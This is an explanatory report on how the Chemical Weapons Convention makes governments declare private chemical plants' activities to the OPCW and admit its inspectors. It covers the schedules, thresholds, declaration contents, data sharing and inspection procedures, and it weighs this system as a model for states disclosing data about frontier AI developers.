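# Chemical Weapons Convention industry declarations as a model for disclosing private AI company data between states

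## What the Chemical Weapons Convention asks of private industry, and why it is compared with AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires governments to report on parts of their civilian chemical industry. Governments began signing it in Paris in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. It binds 193 countries, which the treaty calls States Parties. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only United Nations members that are not party to it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an intergovernmental body in The Hague, administers the treaty.

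The Convention is best known for the destruction of old arsenals. By July 2023, the States Parties had destroyed all of the roughly 72,300 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared. The treaty also covers companies that have never made a weapon. Governments collect figures from privately owned chemical plants, send them to the OPCW every year, and let its inspectors visit plants to check the figures. This part of the treaty interests people who want governments to know more about AI development in other countries, because private companies also do most of that development.

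### A ban on purposes

The current text of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* begins with each State Party's promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and never to help anyone else do so. Article II's definition of a chemical weapon depends on what someone intends to do with a substance. It covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals that react to form them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. The types and quantities of a chemical must also fit the purpose its owner gives for it. Munitions and equipment designed specifically to deliver toxic chemicals count as chemical weapons too.

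The OPCW explainer *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this rule the "general purpose criterion". Factories all over the world use chlorine, for example, and it is on none of the treaty's lists of dangerous chemicals. A waterworks can lawfully keep a cylinder of chlorine, but that cylinder becomes a chemical weapon once somebody intends to gas people with it. According to the arms control site The Trench, the ban was drafted this way because the treaty had to cover toxic chemicals that nobody had yet invented, which no fixed list could do.

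A ban on purposes is hard to check because governments cannot see a purpose from across a border. Suppose a firm makes a pesticide ingredient in a reactor that could, with some changes, make an ingredient for a nerve agent. The firm breaks no rule, but a neighbouring government may still worry because the firm already has the equipment and skilled staff, and its intentions could change. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* lists the repurposing of existing chemical facilities as one way chemical weapons might return.

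The condition about types and quantities makes intent easier to judge. Inspectors can't observe intentions directly, but they can weigh a chemical and compare the amount with its stated use. Testing gas masks could plausibly require a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes. This helps explain why the treaty's dealings with industry mostly involve figures on what a plant makes and how much.

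### Article VI, the three schedules and the plants outside them

Under Article VI, every State Party may make, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, but must ensure that toxic chemicals on its territory serve only those purposes. So that others can verify this, it must open certain chemicals and plants to international checking. It must send the OPCW a formal report, called a declaration, within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for that state, and further declarations each year. It must also give inspectors access to the plants that the treaty covers. In return, OPCW staff must avoid undue intrusion into lawful chemical work and follow a separate annex on protecting confidential information.

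Checking every toxic chemical in the world would be impractical, so the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, based on how much danger they pose to the ban and how much ordinary industry uses them. A fourth category covers plants that make chemicals on none of the lists, which the treaty calls "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs).

| Category | What belongs in it | Example | Lawful use | Checks under Article VI |
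|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with a history or high potential as weapons, and little or no other use | Sarin, a nerve agent | Research; tests of protective equipment | Systematic inspection and monitoring instruments |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard agent | Pen ink | Data monitoring and inspection |
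| Schedule 3 | Former weapons and other risky chemicals that industry may make in large quantities | Phosgene, a choking agent of the First World War | Manufacture of drugs and pesticides | Data monitoring and inspection |
| OCPF | Plant sites that make unlisted organic chemicals above a set tonnage | A plant that makes acetone | A wide range of consumer and industrial goods | Data monitoring and eventual inspection |

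Thiodiglycol illustrates the problem of "dual use", the term for things with both peaceful and military applications. PreventionWeb's *Chemical Warfare Agents* describes it as both an ingredient of pen ink and a starting material for mustard agents. Banning it would hurt ink makers for little gain, while ignoring it would leave a short route to a weapon unwatched. The treaty therefore permits the trade but requires it to be reported. This affects a wide range of businesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)*, which sets out the American rules, lists flame retardants, dyes and insecticides among the uses of Schedule 2 chemicals, and plastics, batteries and perfumes among those of Schedule 3 chemicals.

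Unlike scheduled chemical sites, OCPFs are covered because of what the plant could make, whatever it makes now. When its inspectors reached their thousandth such site, in France, the OPCW (2012) explained that the layout and complexity of these plants mean an owner could potentially convert them to make chemical weapons or related materials. At that time OCPFs, whose products appeared on no schedule, made up about 85 per cent of the nearly 5,000 sites worldwide that the OPCW could inspect. OCPFs are the category closest to the worry about AI, where the same computers and staff can serve many purposes.

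The ban can apply to chemicals that are not on the schedules. The treaty text states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons"; they only identify chemicals for verification. States Parties can also change them, and four new entries in Schedule 1 took effect in June 2020. Chlorine is on no schedule, and because it is not a carbon compound, the OCPF rules do not cover it either. A company can make thousands of tonnes of it without that output appearing in any declaration, although using one canister to kill would violate the treaty. Any similar arrangement for AI would have to decide separately which conduct is unacceptable and which activities governments should report.

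### The treaty binds states, and national law binds companies

Only states can join the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a chemical company has no direct obligations to the OPCW. Member states vote in the Conference of the States Parties, the OPCW's highest organ, which elects a smaller Executive Council. A permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, receives the declarations and sends out the inspectors.

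Article VII extends the treaty to private firms. It requires each State Party to prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, and to make violations a crime. A company that makes chemical weapons can therefore be prosecuted in its own country. Each State Party must also set up or designate a National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW and with other States Parties. In practice, National Authorities and the agencies that work with them collect the companies' figures, submit the declarations and receive the inspectors. In the United States, the National Authority is the State Department, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles private plants. In Britain, it is the energy ministry, according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide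 for firms that expect an inspection.

A government that joins the treaty still needs domestic legislation to demand data from its companies, and that legislation can come late. Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, before the treaty took effect. The treaty began to bind both the United States and India on 29 April 1997, but Congress did not pass the American implementing law until October 1998, and nearly all of India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* came into force only on 1 July 2005. In the meantime, both governments owed declarations about their industry, but the laws written to collect that information from companies were not in operation. The American regulations now "compel the submission of information" from private facilities and require them to admit OPCW inspectors. An AI treaty that followed this pattern would not bind a company until the legislature in the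 company's country had acted.

### What governments cannot see in AI

Private companies build most of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, often called frontier AI developers, hold information that matters to governments at home and abroad, such as what their unreleased models can do, how they test them, and what they plan to train next. A government can pass laws for developers on its own territory. To learn about developers abroad, it can read what they publish, try their products, and rely on its intelligence services. No treaty requires states to tell each other what their AI companies are developing.

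Some of the missing information concerns chemical weapons directly. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) begins with a job advertisement by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. The hire would design tests of what Claude can do in those fields and respond when users' questions become alarming. Sofi, a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, compares the job to that of a treaty body's verification officers, except that those officers answer to governments, while Anthropic's employee answers to a chief executive and a board.

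Domestic rules have begun to appear. Sofi lists a Californian law and parts of the European Union's AI Act, which require frontier developers to publish their risk management frameworks, and a New York law with similar duties that takes effect in 2027. None of the three specifically covers tests of a model's usefulness for weapons. They also differ from chemical declarations because they make companies answerable to a regulator or the public but do not require one government to report on its industry to another.

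Voluntary promises give a foreign government even less to rely on, because the company can withdraw them. Sofi recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development if it could not show adequate safeguards, arguing that one company's promises do not work when competitors make no equivalent ones.

The OPCW cannot fill the gap because it has no authority to make an AI company hand over test results or consult it before releasing a model. Its interest in AI follows from its mandate, which is chemistry. In 2025 it convened a working group of 15 experts. The group's report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), examines how AI may help chemists plan the synthesis of a substance, how criminals or states might misuse that help, and how the OPCW could use AI itself, for example to process declarations. According to the OPCW's *Summary of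 the Third Meeting* (2025), one subgroup considered whether existing forms of AI governance could be extended under the treaty's framework to set limits on high-risk models. The final report's 16 recommendations do not go that far with AI developers. They propose that the OPCW keep a list of companies offering AI tools for chemical synthesis, make those companies aware of the risks, and build partnerships with developers.

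The comparison with industry declarations concerns only the arrangement by which governments report on private firms. Several published proposals draw on that arrangement or on similar ones. The comparison is separate from the OPCW's own work on AI, in which the working group studied AI as a possible threat to the chemical weapons ban.

### Reassurance between states, and the route it takes

Interstate reassurance here means evidence that lowers one government's fear of what another government or its companies are doing. The American regulations describe one of the treaty's objectives in nearly the same terms, as assuring States Parties that nobody is converting the lawful activities of chemical producers to weapons work. The British guide describes verification as a "confidence-building measure" that should also deter cheating. A speaker from the International Atomic Energy Agency told the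 OPCW's working group that the purpose of nuclear inspections is to provide reassurance that nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

A declaration that matches what inspectors find at one plant offers some reassurance, but it cannot rule out a secret plant somewhere else. It can still be worth having. The government that supplies it may want it as much as the government that receives it, because a state with no secret weapons program benefits little from not having one if its rivals assume it does and arm themselves in response.

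The second term, state-mediated channel, refers to a route in which a company reports evidence to its own government, which then reports to an international body or to other states. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, an ink manufacturer gives its figures to its own national authorities rather than to the OPCW or a foreign government. Those authorities compile the declaration, and officials from the same government accompany the OPCW inspectors who come to check it. This lets companies deal with authorities they already know and whose laws they already obey. However, the government passing on the information may have its own reasons for wanting it to look harmless.

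Industry declarations for chemicals had two advantages that declarations for AI would lack. States agreed on what to forbid before they asked chemical companies for data, but they have no comparable agreement on which uses or kinds of AI are unacceptable. Inspectors can also weigh and sample what a chemical plant produces, whereas a trained model is a file that its owner can copy. It is unclear whether a system designed for chemicals could provide information about AI development that companies would be willing to hand over and a rival government would be willing to believe.

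## How a company's figures become a government's declaration

A chemical declaration starts with a plant's records of what it made, used and shipped. The company works out whether it handled enough of a covered chemical to report, fills in its government's forms and sends them to the responsible office. Officials there check the figures, combine them with those of other companies and send the result to the OPCW in The Hague. Other governments can then ask the OPCW for parts of it. The information becomes less detailed along the way. The company knows its customers and prices, the OPCW receives yearly totals, and another government may receive no quantities.

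The treaty sets what governments must declare to the OPCW and by when, but each government decides how to collect the data from its companies. When the States Parties adopted guidelines on reporting imports and exports, they added that the guidelines do not "dictate how and on what basis States Parties should collect data".

### What a plant has to count

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains the treaty's rules for Schedule 2 chemicals. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, revised in January 2022, is a non-binding guide to applying the rules for all the schedules.

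Whether an activity counts depends on how the treaty defines producing, processing and consuming. Producing a chemical means forming it through a chemical reaction. Processing means treating it physically, for instance by purifying or mixing it, without turning it into a different chemical. Consuming means converting it into a different chemical. All three activities count for Schedule 2, but only production counts for Schedule 3 and for OCPFs. A site that only imports or exports a Schedule 2 chemical does not have to appear in the declaration, but its trade is included in the national totals.

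These definitions don't always match the way companies describe themselves. A firm that buys the active ingredient of a pesticide and blends it into a finished product may call itself a pesticide producer, but it has no OCPF production to declare because no chemical reaction takes place on its site. A plastics maker can wrongly assume that it has nothing to declare because polymers don't count towards the OCPF total. The smaller molecules that it makes on site and links into polymers usually do count.

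Governments need not declare dilute mixtures, which are those containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or of a chemical in part B of Schedule 2. For the more dangerous chemicals in part A of Schedule 2, the limit is generally 1 per cent. For mixtures above these limits, the company reports only the weight of the scheduled chemical itself, to three significant figures. In the OPCW handbook's example, a site that consumed 12 tonnes of a 65 per cent solution reports 7.80 tonnes.

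Some chemicals exist only briefly inside a process line, where one reaction forms them and the next uses them up. If such a chemical is stable enough that the company could have isolated it, making it counts as production under the treaty. The company may not have measured the amount, so for Schedule 2 chemicals it can declare a calculated figure.

### The quantities that trigger a declaration or an inspection

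The treaty sets one threshold above which a government must declare a plant and another above which OPCW inspectors may routinely visit it.

| Category | What counts | Declare above | Open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, with an asterisk (the incapacitating agent BZ) | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other chemicals in Schedule 2, part A | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
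| Schedule 2, part B | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF: all unlisted organic chemicals at a site | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF: one unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production by synthesis in a plant | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The OCPF threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine because a plant that already handles these elements is closer to being able to make a weapon. Nerve agents such as sarin contain phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard agent contains sulfur. Sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons (compounds of just carbon and hydrogen) are exempt from the OCPF rules, regardless of size.

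For Schedule 2, the declaration threshold applies to each plant, meaning a fairly self-contained building or area within a larger site. It applies to each of the previous three calendar years and to the year ahead. If a plant crosses the threshold once, its site therefore stays in the declarations for three annual filings, even if the plant stops making the chemical straight afterwards. Schedule 3 covers only one past year.

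The OPCW receives figures from plants that fall between the reporting and inspection thresholds, but its routine inspectors will not check them. For example, a plant that makes 5 tonnes of a part B chemical must report the amount but is too small for a routine inspection. The 200-tonne OCPF rule leaves no such gap, because every site that a government lists under it is open to inspection.

### The yearly timetable

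After its first declaration, a state reports on its industry twice a year, once looking back and once looking forward.

The declaration on past activities is due within 90 days after the end of the calendar year. It covers Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals and updates the list of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). The declaration on anticipated activities, which is not required for OCPFs, is due at least 60 days before the year it covers. According to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025), the deadline for 2026 was 1 November 2025.

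The treaty also requires updates when plans change. If a plant's operator decides to start making a Schedule 2 chemical after the government has submitted its forecast, the government must tell the OPCW at least five days before production begins. The same applies if the operator raises the plant's planned output of a Schedule 2 chemical. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the government must report a planned increase only if it moves the plant into a higher output range or across a threshold. The forecasts help the OPCW plan its inspections, and its handbook recommends giving the expected dates of Schedule 2 work to within about three months.

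Some governments left a site out of their annual update to the OCPF list, believing that this removed it. The Technical Secretariat assumed that the site was still running at its last declared level, and inspectors went to the wrong places as a result. In 2008 the Secretariat recommended that governments replace the whole list every year, and on average they now do so for 99 per cent of OCPFs.

### What the declaration contains

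A Schedule 2 declaration has a national part and a plant part. The national part gives the total amount of each chemical that the country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and breaks down the trade by partner country. It names no companies. If trade with a particular country was below the declaration threshold, the government can write "<1" (less than 1 tonne, for a part B chemical) instead of the exact amount.

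The plant part is much more detailed. For the site as a whole, the government gives its name, owner and address, and the number of declared Schedule 3 plants on it. For each Schedule 2 plant there, it gives:

- the plant's name, operator and exact position within the site;
- its main activities, and whether it produces, processes or consumes the chemical;
- whether it is dedicated to that work or also does other things;
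- its production capacity for each declared chemical.

The government then identifies each chemical by name, structural formula and registry number. It reports how much the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported during the year, and for what purpose. If the company sold the chemical domestically, the declaration shows whether it went to another manufacturer, a trader or someone else. If the company exported it directly, the declaration lists the destination countries. The forecast for the following year covers expected production, processing and consumption, with dates, but not trade.

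A plant's capacity is the amount of a declared chemical it could make in a year. Companies normally take this figure from a test run under conditions that maximise output, or from the plant's design if no test figure exists. For a plant that makes several products, the calculation assumes that it makes only the declared chemical all year. If a plant reported 12 tonnes of production and 200 tonnes of capacity, the OPCW would learn how quickly its output could rise.

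The other categories require less. Governments report a Schedule 3 site's output as a code for a range of tonnages. For an OCPF, Part IX of the annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site requires only the site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of relevant plants, and a rough level of production. Governments report a site's total output as under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or over 10,000 tonnes. For plants that make chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the lowest range is split at 200 tonnes. Governments describe the main activities with product-group codes and do not have to name individual chemicals.

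Ranges spare companies from revealing exact output, but they can hide large changes. An OCPF whose output rose ninefold, from 1,100 to 9,900 tonnes, would report the same range in both years. The treaty thus collects the least information about OCPFs, the category that most resembles AI development.

### How the United States and Britain collect the data

In the United States, the figures pass through two government departments. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) required companies to send their declarations to the bureau, a part of the Commerce Department that later became the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Commerce checks the declarations, adds up the national totals and passes the results to the State Department, which sends them to The Hague as the US National Authority.

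The American rules required an initial declaration, yearly declarations on past and anticipated activities, and a one-time declaration from any facility that had made Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals for weapons since the start of 1946. Schedule 1 facilities had to declare if they made more than 100 grams in a year, and all of them were open to routine inspection. Under the law behind these rules, the government can require only the reports that the National Authority reasonably needs for its own reports to the OPCW.

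Some company data never leaves the country. A firm that trades in a scheduled chemical, but does not make or use enough of it to require a declaration, must still report its imports and exports. Commerce adds these to the national totals, which the State Department sends to the OPCW without identifying the firm or giving details of its facility.

The first American deadlines show why a government needs companies to report early. Companies had to submit their initial declarations and their declarations for 1997, 1998 and 1999 to the Commerce Department by 30 March 2000. The government's own declaration for 1999 was due under the treaty on the same day, so officials had no time to check and combine the companies' figures before they were due in The Hague. Officials had more time for the first forecasts, because companies had to submit their Schedule 2 and 3 plans for 2001 by 3 September 2000,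 about two months before the government's deadline.

American companies can now use accounts on an electronic system called Web-DESI. In the first three months of 2027, the OPCW will not yet have the American figures for 2026, so it could select an OCPF for inspection based on what the site made in 2025. According to BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, sites that will make no more than 200 tonnes in 2026 should file a "Change in Inspection Status" form by 14 December 2026 to avoid an unnecessary inspection.

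Britain has a shorter chain because the energy ministry is itself the National Authority. The UK government's 2025 annual report on the Chemical Weapons Act describes two declarations, an "Annual Past Declaration" and one on anticipated activities. The government reports more types of activity for more dangerous chemicals. For Schedule 3 chemicals, it reports production, imports and exports. Schedule 2 adds processing and consumption, and Schedule 1 also adds acquisition and storage.

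### The last step to The Hague

The OPCW gives governments free software for assembling declarations. The current version, released in February 2020, can encrypt the finished file, and companies can use the same system to send their data to the National Authority. A government can send its declaration to the OPCW through a secure electronic channel called SIX. By 21 April 2026, the OPCW had received 72 declarations on activities in 2025, 42 of them through SIX (OPCW 2026).

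Governments that do not use SIX must have an official representative deliver any confidential papers by hand. The representative makes an appointment, shows an OPCW identity card and hands over the documents in front of at least one member of staff. The OPCW handbook tells governments not to send classified material by email, post, courier or ordinary fax.

The Secretariat then looks for errors and gaps. It compares one country's declared exports with another's declared imports, and it can ask a government to explain a figure. The States Parties have urged one another to answer such requests within 90 days.

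### What other governments can see

Paragraph 11 of Part VII of the Verification Annex lists the Schedule 2 information that the OPCW must send to any State Party that asks. The list covers the names, owners and addresses of plant sites, the names and main activities of the plants, and the identity of the chemicals. It also covers whether a plant produces, processes or consumes the chemical, and whether it does anything else with it, such as storing it. The list omits tonnages, production capacity, purposes, and whether the plant is dedicated to one kind of work or can switch between several, although that last detail would interest a government worried about conversion.

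The rules give other states more information about past production for weapons. If a site once made a Schedule 2 chemical for weapons, other states can learn how much it made, when it made it, and, if the declaring state knows, where the chemical went. They can also learn the plant's present capacity.

Elsewhere, the treaty seems to require more disclosure. Under paragraph 2(b) of its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the OPCW must routinely give States Parties the data they need to be assured that others are complying. This data includes the annual declarations, "in accordance with the provisions set forth in the Verification Annex".

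That phrase may limit what the OPCW passes on, in which case paragraph 11 governs and the OPCW does not share the tonnages with other governments. Or it may only describe how states prepare their declarations, in which case every government should receive the declarations in full.

Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017), States Parties have "a primary and unconditional need to know" the data that paragraph 2(b) covers. The OPCW can share this data even if it has a high secrecy classification, and the state that supplied it cannot block the sharing. But these rules do not specify which fields paragraph 2(b) covers, so they do not settle which meaning is right.

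The declaration forms suggest the narrower meaning. Several Schedule 2 forms in the OPCW handbook use a symbol to mark information that "will be provided to other States Parties" under paragraph 11. The OPCW would have little reason to mark some fields if every government received all of them. The forms for production capacity and for national trade by country do not have this symbol. The forms are evidence of how the OPCW expects the system to work, but they do not establish what the Secretariat has sent to governments.

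A government that wants more information for a particular purpose, such as settling a doubt about another state's compliance, can request it. Under the OPCW policy, the Director-General or a delegated senior official must confirm that the government needs the information, and the state it concerns must agree. A state whose compliance is in doubt therefore has a say in what the other government learns this way.

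The OCPF rules have a similar but smaller uncertainty about whether other states can request the sites' output ranges. Part IX lets other states request the lists of sites, "including" their names, owners, addresses, main activities and approximate number of plants. That sentence does not mention the output ranges, but they are part of the lists.

If the narrower meaning is correct, another government receives something like a directory of plants. It can compare the directory with its own intelligence and notice if a plant it knows about is missing. But it receives neither the amount of a chemical nor the stated use, so it has to rely on the OPCW to judge whether the two fit, which is one of the treaty's main tests of whether a chemical is lawful.

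### An example: 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol

Suppose a plant that had never handled thiodiglycol before made 12 tonnes of it in 2025. It sold 9 tonnes to an ink maker in its own country and exported the rest, 2.5 tonnes to one country and 0.5 tonnes to another. It could make 20 tonnes a year if it made nothing else.

Thiodiglycol is in part B of Schedule 2. Twelve tonnes is above the 1-tonne threshold for declaration and the 10-tonne threshold for inspection, so the plant must report and can expect a visit from OPCW inspectors.

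If the company had planned this work in good time, its government would have included it in the forecast due at the start of November 2024. If the company decided later, the government had to notify the OPCW at least five days before production began. The company then gave its government the actual figures early in 2026, and the government's declaration on 2025 was due in The Hague by 31 March. Under paragraph 11, the plant's data would divide like this:

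| Information about the plant | OPCW receives it | Other states can request it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, owner and address of the site | Yes | Yes |
| Building in which the plant operates | Yes | No |
| Main activities of the plant | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical: thiodiglycol | Yes | Yes |
| Activity: production | Yes | Yes |
| Amount produced: 12.0 tonnes | Yes | No |
| Amount exported: 3.00 tonnes | Yes | No |
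| Production capacity: 20.0 tonnes | Yes | No |
| Purposes: sale to industry at home, and direct export | Yes | No |

The ink maker also has to report, because it processed 9 tonnes, which is enough for a declaration but not for a routine inspection. The OPCW can therefore check the producer's account against the ink maker's. The producer made 12 tonnes and exported 3, which leaves the 9 tonnes that the ink maker says it used. If the ink maker had declared only 4 tonnes, the Secretariat would have reason to ask where the other 5 went.

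The government also includes the exports in its national totals. It reports 2.50 tonnes exported to the first country and can write "<1" for the half-tonne exported to the second. The first country should declare a matching import, but the second need not declare its import if that half-tonne was all the thiodiglycol it imported that year.

If this were the only plant in the country that made thiodiglycol, the national production total would also be 12.0 tonnes and would reveal the plant's output. Whether a foreign government could see that total depends on the unsettled meaning of paragraph 2(b). Under paragraph 11 alone, it would know that the plant makes thiodiglycol and where the plant is, but not whether it made 12 tonnes or 1,200.

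## How international inspectors check a private plant

Once the OPCW has a figure of 12 tonnes for the thiodiglycol plant, it can send inspectors to check it. The inspectors deal officially with the government, whose officials receive the notice, meet them at the airport, stay with them on the site and countersign their findings. The company's staff show the inspectors round and bring out the records, but the treaty obliges the government, not the company, to answer the inspectors.

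The *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part II*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains the general rules for inspections. Part VII adds rules for Schedule 2 sites, Part VIII for Schedule 3 sites, and Part IX for other chemical production facilities (OCPFs).

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the OPCW chooses a site | By risk | Weighted random draw | Weighted random draw |
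| Minimum notice before inspectors reach the site | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Maximum time on site, unless both sides agree to extend it | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Facility agreement (written inspection rules for one site) | Normally | Only if the government asks | Only if the government asks |
| Access to records | Yes, as appropriate | Only by agreement | Only by agreement |
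| Maximum inspections per site each year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Yearly cap for the whole country | None | 20 or fewer, shared with OCPFs | 20 or fewer, shared with Schedule 3 |

Schedule 1 facilities face stricter rules. The OPCW can give as little as 24 hours' notice before its inspectors enter the country, and the treaty sets no limit on how long they stay.

### How the OPCW chooses a site

A new Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold should receive its first inspection within a year of first declaring the activity. During this visit, inspectors assess the site's risk, which helps the OPCW decide how often and how closely to inspect it afterwards. They consider how toxic the chemical and its end products are, how much of the chemical and its ingredients the site stores, and how much the plant could make. They also consider how easily the site could switch to producing toxic chemicals and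 filling containers with them. The Technical Secretariat must schedule inspections so that nobody can predict the exact dates. According to the UK government, inspectors have visited British Schedule 2 sites every three to four years on average.

The OPCW uses a weighted random draw to choose which Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs to inspect. Every eligible site can be selected, but some are more likely to be chosen than others. One weighting factor spreads inspections fairly across the world, and another reflects what the Secretariat knows about the site and its work. The manager of an ordinary plant therefore can't rule out a visit, while the OPCW can direct more inspections to the plants that concern it most.

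For OCPFs, the treaty adds a third factor, proposals from States Parties, but it left the basis for those proposals to be decided later. The American law on inspections, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, lists only the first two factors. OCPF inspections also began later than the others because the treaty delayed them until its fourth year, which the Bureau of Export Administration said started on 29 April 2000.

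The treaty caps the combined number of Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a country can receive in a year at three plus 5 per cent of the sites it has declared in those two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 40 such sites can receive at most five inspections (3 + 2), enough to reach one site in eight. A country with 340 sites can receive 20 (3 + 17), enough for one site in 17. A country with 1,000 sites can also receive only 20, enough for one in 50.

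The cap reduces the system's cost and its burden on industry, but it means inspectors check the smallest share of plants in the countries that have the most. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than chemical plants, so an AI treaty would have less need for such a cap.

### Notice to the government and the company

The OPCW's Director-General sends the notice of inspection to the government, which must acknowledge it within an hour. The notice gives the site, the type of inspection, the inspectors' names, and the time and place of their arrival. A government can reject individual inspectors without giving a reason, but it must do so before it receives the notice. If it objects to someone it has already accepted, the objection takes effect only after 30 days.

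In Britain, the National Authority telephones the company as soon as the notice arrives and then confirms the details in writing. In the United States, the State Department sends the company a written notice within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, asks whether the company consents to the inspection and whether it wants help preparing. If the company wants help, BIS can send staff before the inspectors arrive to go through the briefing and the records with it.

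The treaty's notice periods start when the OPCW informs the government. If the State Department takes the full six hours to notify the plant, an American Schedule 2 plant may have only 42 hours to prepare.

### When an American owner refuses entry

The US government must ask for the owner's consent before any inspection, and the U.S. Code lets the owner refuse "for any reason or no reason". Under BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the company has four hours to agree. If it does not, BIS asks a judge for an administrative search warrant.

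The government does not have to show that the company has done anything wrong. It has to give the judge a sworn statement showing that:

- the treaty is in force for the United States, and the site must report data and is open to routine inspection;
- the inspection has one of the purposes that the law allows for that kind of site;
- the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year and, for a Schedule 3 site or OCPF, the visit will not take the national total above 20;
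- the OPCW followed the treaty's procedure for choosing the site;
- the visit will stay within the treaty's time limits, unless the company agrees to a longer one.

The statement must also list the areas, items and documents that the inspectors will search, and give the earliest time the inspection can start and the latest it can finish. The judge hears only the government's side unless the government asks for a different procedure. If the statement meets the requirements, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. Another government can request a challenge inspection if it suspects a violation. If the owner refuses, a challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

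Another section of the same law makes it illegal to wilfully refuse entry to an authorised inspection or to obstruct it. Together, these provisions appear to let an owner insist on a warrant but not refuse inspectors who have one. Britain relies more directly on the threat of prosecution. A company that does not give inspectors sufficient access is liable under section 25 of the Chemical Weapons Act.

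An American company that objects to an inspection can delay it for as long as it takes to get a warrant, but the President could block it, which is more serious for a foreign government seeking reassurance. The U.S. Code allows the President to deny an inspection of any facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security. The treaty's rules for routine inspections contain no such exception, and the UK government tells British companies that States Parties cannot refuse an OPCW inspection.

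### Arrival and the company's briefing

A routine team usually has two to four inspectors, or up to six if it plans to take samples. They are full-time OPCW staff with diplomatic immunity. In Britain, two officials from the energy ministry and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down normally escort them.

The escorts meet the team at an airport the government has designated for inspections. The inspectors hand over their mandate, a document signed by the Director-General that states the site, the aims of the inspection and any special instructions. The inspectors may not go beyond this mandate. The escorts check the inspectors' passports and compare their equipment with a list of approved items, and can exclude equipment that does not match. If the team needs help to reach the plant within 12 hours of arriving in the country, the government must provide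 it.

When inspectors arrive at the plant, company representatives brief them on the site, its work, the safety rules and the arrangements for the visit. The treaty limits this briefing to three hours, although the UK government says one hour is usually enough. The inspectors need the briefing because a declaration contains little information about how a plant works. They may know that a site makes thiodiglycol, for example, without knowing which building holds the raw materials or how the product leaves the reactor.

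The briefing does not count towards the 24 or 96 hours of inspection time. BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* advises companies that a good briefing can shorten the visit. The company provides a room that the inspectors can lock and seal whenever they leave.

### What the inspectors are looking for

At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors have three specific aims:

- to verify that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and, above all, is not making any;
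- to verify that the amounts of Schedule 2 chemicals it produced, processed or consumed match the declaration;
- to verify that nobody is diverting those chemicals to weapons.

At Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), inspectors check generally that the site's activities match its declaration, but their only specific aim is to check that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. An OCPF declaration doesn't give an exact quantity of a named chemical for inspectors to trace. It is most useful for them to find out whether anyone has used the site's equipment to make a weapon, and production of a Schedule 1 chemical would be the clearest sign.

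Inspectors often begin with a tour of the whole site. They then agree with the escorts and the company on a plan for the closer inspection. At a Schedule 2 or 3 plant, they can follow the chemical's path from the delivery area through the pipes to the reactor, and on to storage or waste treatment. They can look at the outside of the reactor and at the equipment that controls it.

The UK guide's checklist for companies also includes laboratories, disused plants, first-aid rooms and fire stations. Inspectors ask about air filters, vapour detectors, corrosion-resistant reactors, security fences and the medicines that first-aiders keep. The guide does not explain each item, but together they could reveal that a site's equipment doesn't fit what the company says it makes there. For example, a company that says it makes a mild solvent would have trouble explaining heavy air filtration and a large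 stock of nerve-agent antidotes.

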